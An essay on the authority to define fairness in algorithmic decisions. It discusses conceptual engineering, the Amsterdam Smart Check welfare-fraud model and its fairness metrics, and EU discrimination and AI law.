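*Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (Queloz and Bieber, 2021) goes further and argues that a free society should want changes of this kind to be difficult. Queloz and Bieber point out that societies can create control over concepts if they choose. The World Health Organization, for example, regularly revises a classification of diseases that doctors, insurers and regulators then use. They fear that if an elected government set up a ministry with similar power over every word, a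 later government would abuse it. They cite Victor Klemperer's account of how the Nazis narrowed "heroism" to military daring, mainly by repeating that use of the word for 12 years in newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks.

They also object that such a ministry would undermine consent. Citizens are supposed to judge whether their government uses its power legitimately, and a government that controlled their concept of legitimacy could make sure they judged in its favor. Elections would not solve the problem, because people would vote with the concepts the ministry had given them. A welfare office that ran a risk model and also controlled what the public meant by "fair" would have much the same control over how the public judged it.

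No bank has anything like this power. Queloz and Bieber accept that their objection weakens as control becomes more limited, so it is a strong objection to deliberately changing the shared concept of fairness but a much weaker one to defining a term for one bank's reports.

### A political dispute in technical form

A data team can also influence a political dispute without trying to change anyone's language. Green and Hu (2018) object in *The Myth in the Methodology* that researchers who optimize a fairness measure treat a political disagreement as a technical problem. One of their examples is the numerical measure of similarity that some computer scientists use to apply the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Whoever chooses the measure decides which similarities matter, and that decision then looks like part of the mathematics.

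Statistical comparisons between groups leave out other complaints. COMPAS made many mistakes about both Black and white defendants, which would be concerning even if the mistakes had been evenly distributed. Comparing error rates also can't show whether courts should use predictions for sentencing at all.

Green and Hu also worry that a model can change policy without any public decision. Judges who sentence offenders try to prevent further crimes, deter other people, rehabilitate the offender and impose a just punishment. Only the risk of further crimes has been measured in a way that suits machine learning. A judge who sees a risk score may therefore give more weight to preventing further crimes, which would change sentencing policy without a debate in any legislature. Green and Hu present this as a danger and do not show that it has happened.

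They conclude that designing such tools should involve democratic deliberation as much as technical analysis. This is a strong objection to a team that picks a measure before anyone outside has discussed it. But deliberation doesn't remove the need for measures. After debating fair lending, a parliament still has to tell lenders what to check, and engineers may then optimize a measure because the public's representatives asked them to.

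Such a debate also raises the question of which words to use. In their draft paper *Plain Language Politics*, Flanigan and Davis (2022) argue that reformers should use words whose meaning their opponents share. They think attempts to revise politically charged words provoke a backlash, because people resist concepts they associate with the other side. They also think such attempts favor educated people, who tend to set the new usage and correct everyone else. In one of their examples, Betty stops saying "illegal immigrant" after James corrects her. James may believe he has persuaded her, but she has only changed her vocabulary, and neither has learned anything about the other's reasons.

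On this view, a campaigner should not try to redefine "fair lending". She could instead say, "Among applicants who would repay, this bank rejects women more often than men." The bank's defenders can dispute that, or accept it and deny that it matters, without first accepting her definition.

The revision of "rape" to include assaults by a husband is an obvious counterexample. Flanigan and Davis reply that reformers ended another injustice of the same period, the ban on married women owning property, without redefining "property" or "marriage". They suggest that reformers could have given assaults by husbands a separate name. But a separate name might have suggested a lesser wrong, when the point was that it was the same wrong. Much of Flanigan and Davis's evidence also comes from partisan conflict in the United States, so it may not apply to a technical term in a bank's report. Plain language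 also has a limit here, since everybody in the debate already shares the word "fair", and this has not settled how large a gap in approval rates to accept.

### What can authorize a limited revision

Conceptual engineers can answer part of the authority problem by stating what a revised concept is for. If Köhler and Veluwenkamp are right that a concept's function can give people good reason to have it, people who accept the purpose have a reason to accept a concept that serves it. Van de Poel thinks this makes the problem less severe for specific concepts. He adds that the professionals who develop such concepts often have some authority to do so, as astronomers did with "planet".

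Queloz and Bieber also make an exception for professions that need a common terminology, such as medicine and law, as long as the people in control face three checks. They should have power over only one domain, say openly that they are revising a concept, and be accountable, for instance because others can vote them out. The lender could meet the first two checks quite easily by defining "approval gap" for small personal loans and publishing its reasons.

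The third is harder. When astronomers decided that Pluto was not a planet, the people who had to work with the new definition were mostly astronomers. A definition of fairness can affect who gets a loan, and a refused applicant does not belong to the data scientists' profession and cannot vote anyone out of it. The stated function may not persuade her either. If the lender chose its measure to settle disputes with campaigners, and she wants to know why the lender refused her, the measure serves a purpose she doesn't share.

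Another reply is that designers must adopt some standard, so it is better to do so openly. Mulligan and colleagues similarly say that a shared vocabulary for fairness can give "political visibility" to values that would otherwise be settled unnoticed through technical choices. This seems right, because applicants cannot object to a standard they have never heard of. But they also need somewhere to object and someone who has to respond, since a lender can publish its definition and still ignore every letter about it.

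### Participation without a procedure

*The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) proposes that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness in context and give the people affected a way to assent or dissent. This would stop an engineer from defining fairness alone, but the proposition itself does not specify what should happen when people dissent.

In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) reconsider the design of a drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between a city and a remote village in the Peruvian Amazon. They argue that value sensitive design has a similar gap. The method tells designers to study people's values, but it is not committed to any ethical theory and has no procedure for separating good values from bad ones or ranking them when they conflict. Cenci and Cawthorne cite a review by Winkler and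 Spiekermann, which found that many projects do not identify their stakeholders accurately. In practice, they argue, designers and funders often choose the values themselves or take them from a ready-made list.

Cenci and Cawthorne's remedy draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be, and leaves the ranking of these abilities to public reasoning. As many interested people as possible would deliberate about which values matter most for a given technology. Cenci and Cawthorne think the resulting ranking could be objective enough to justify a design.

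A good procedure can give people a reason to accept a result they argued against. Its authority is harder to establish when the subject is fairness, because participants who disagree about what is fair may also disagree about whether the procedure is fair. Someone has to decide whom to invite, how to count their views and whether they may reject the project. Amsterdam faced the last question when it consulted welfare recipients about a model that would screen their applications.

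### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check together, using code and results the city disclosed. The magazine's story also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods.

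Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped its Smart Check model would flag fewer people than caseworkers did, and do so more accurately. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations.

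In this case, the positives are applications that merit investigation, so a false positive is an applicant whom the model flags for no good reason. Lighthouse Reports compared four measures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
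| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and harder on everyone else by the other three. The city chose the false positive share, in the third row, because it wanted each group to carry an equal burden of needless investigations. It rejected the measure in the second row as too focused on the model's efficiency.

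Equal false positive shares are not the same as equal false positive rates. If p is the share of a group's applications that merit investigation, then

false positive share = FPR × (1 − p).

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others. If the city had brought the false positive share down to 13.7 percent in both groups, the model would still have flagged about 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones. The city could then have rightly said that both groups carried the same burden, but a migrant who did not merit investigation could also have rightly said that people like her were more likely to face one.

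To correct the first model, the team changed the weight of each past case in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the two groups now differed substantially more in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. The disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not tried to protect, also grew substantially.

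By then the city had already lost the support of its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients' interests. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. The council persuaded staff to make changes, including using fewer variables and leaving out age, but stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council objected to the whole project, so no choice of fairness measure would have resolved its objection.

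The city went ahead. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. In the 2023 pilot, which ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and people it flagged could face real investigations. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, the opposite of the first model's biases. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

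Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold would not explain why the biases reversed. The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. If they did not, as Lighthouse Reports states, the city could not directly compare the caseworkers with the model.

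In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Its manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision".

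The Participation Council could change the model but not stop it, so its involvement does not show that the people affected authorized the city's definition of fairness. Giving it a veto would also be hard to defend, since 15 people cannot speak for every welfare recipient, let alone for the residents who pay for welfare. The elected city council had a better claim to decide, but its members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of work, and nobody asked them to vote on it. One council member, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics or ethics and do not fit into a checklist.

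Accountability had some effect. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. The city had chosen a measure openly and tested the pilot against it, so he knew what the critics could say. This supports the view that an open choice is easier to contest, though the decision came only after applicants had gone through the pilot.

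### What the law requires of designers

Legislatures and courts can bind designers in a way that a committee of stakeholders cannot. A 2004 European Union directive prohibited different insurance premiums for women and men, but it let member states keep them where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In its 2011 Test-Achats ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this exception for new contracts from December 21, 2012. It reasoned that the legislature had adopted equal treatment as its aim and could not allow an exception with no time limit. Because the Court relied on the legislature's own aim, it did not need a general theory of fair insurance.

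The ruling limits how far private insurers can apply the conception of fairness that Baumann and Loi defend for them, in which people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. If men's expected claims are higher than women's and the insurer knows nothing else about its clients, it must now charge everyone the same. Predictive parity then fails, as it did for city and rural drivers under a uniform premium. But the law does not require demographic parity. If men's higher claims come from driving longer distances, the insurer may charge by distance, and men will pay more on average. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allow factors correlated with sex as long as they affect risk in their own right.

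Fixed measures also fit other areas of EU discrimination law poorly. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that the Court has never consistently defined how large the disadvantage must be, which groups to compare or what evidence is enough. Judges decide these questions case by case. A developer therefore cannot write a test that a model passes if and only if it is lawful.

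Wachter and colleagues propose a statistic they call conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point for judges. An analyst checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. If women are 55 percent of the applicants a lender refuses and 45 percent of those it approves, but the difference disappears within each income band, then income statistically accounts for the difference. The court must still decide whether the lender may rely on income in this way.

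Correcting a disparity can itself create legal problems. A lender that sets a lower threshold for women than for men treats applicants differently because of their sex, which EU law allows only in limited circumstances. The lender also cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred.

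The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers and users of high-risk systems but doesn't choose a measure of fairness for them. High-risk uses include credit scoring, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Developers must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps against them. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role. Refused applicants are more likely to want this than a comparison of approval rates. Most of these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and welfare.

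Under the Act, public bodies and lenders must also assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. A non-binding recital suggests that they could involve representatives of the affected groups. Amsterdam involved such representatives, but the recital would not have required the city to stop when the Participation Council told it to.
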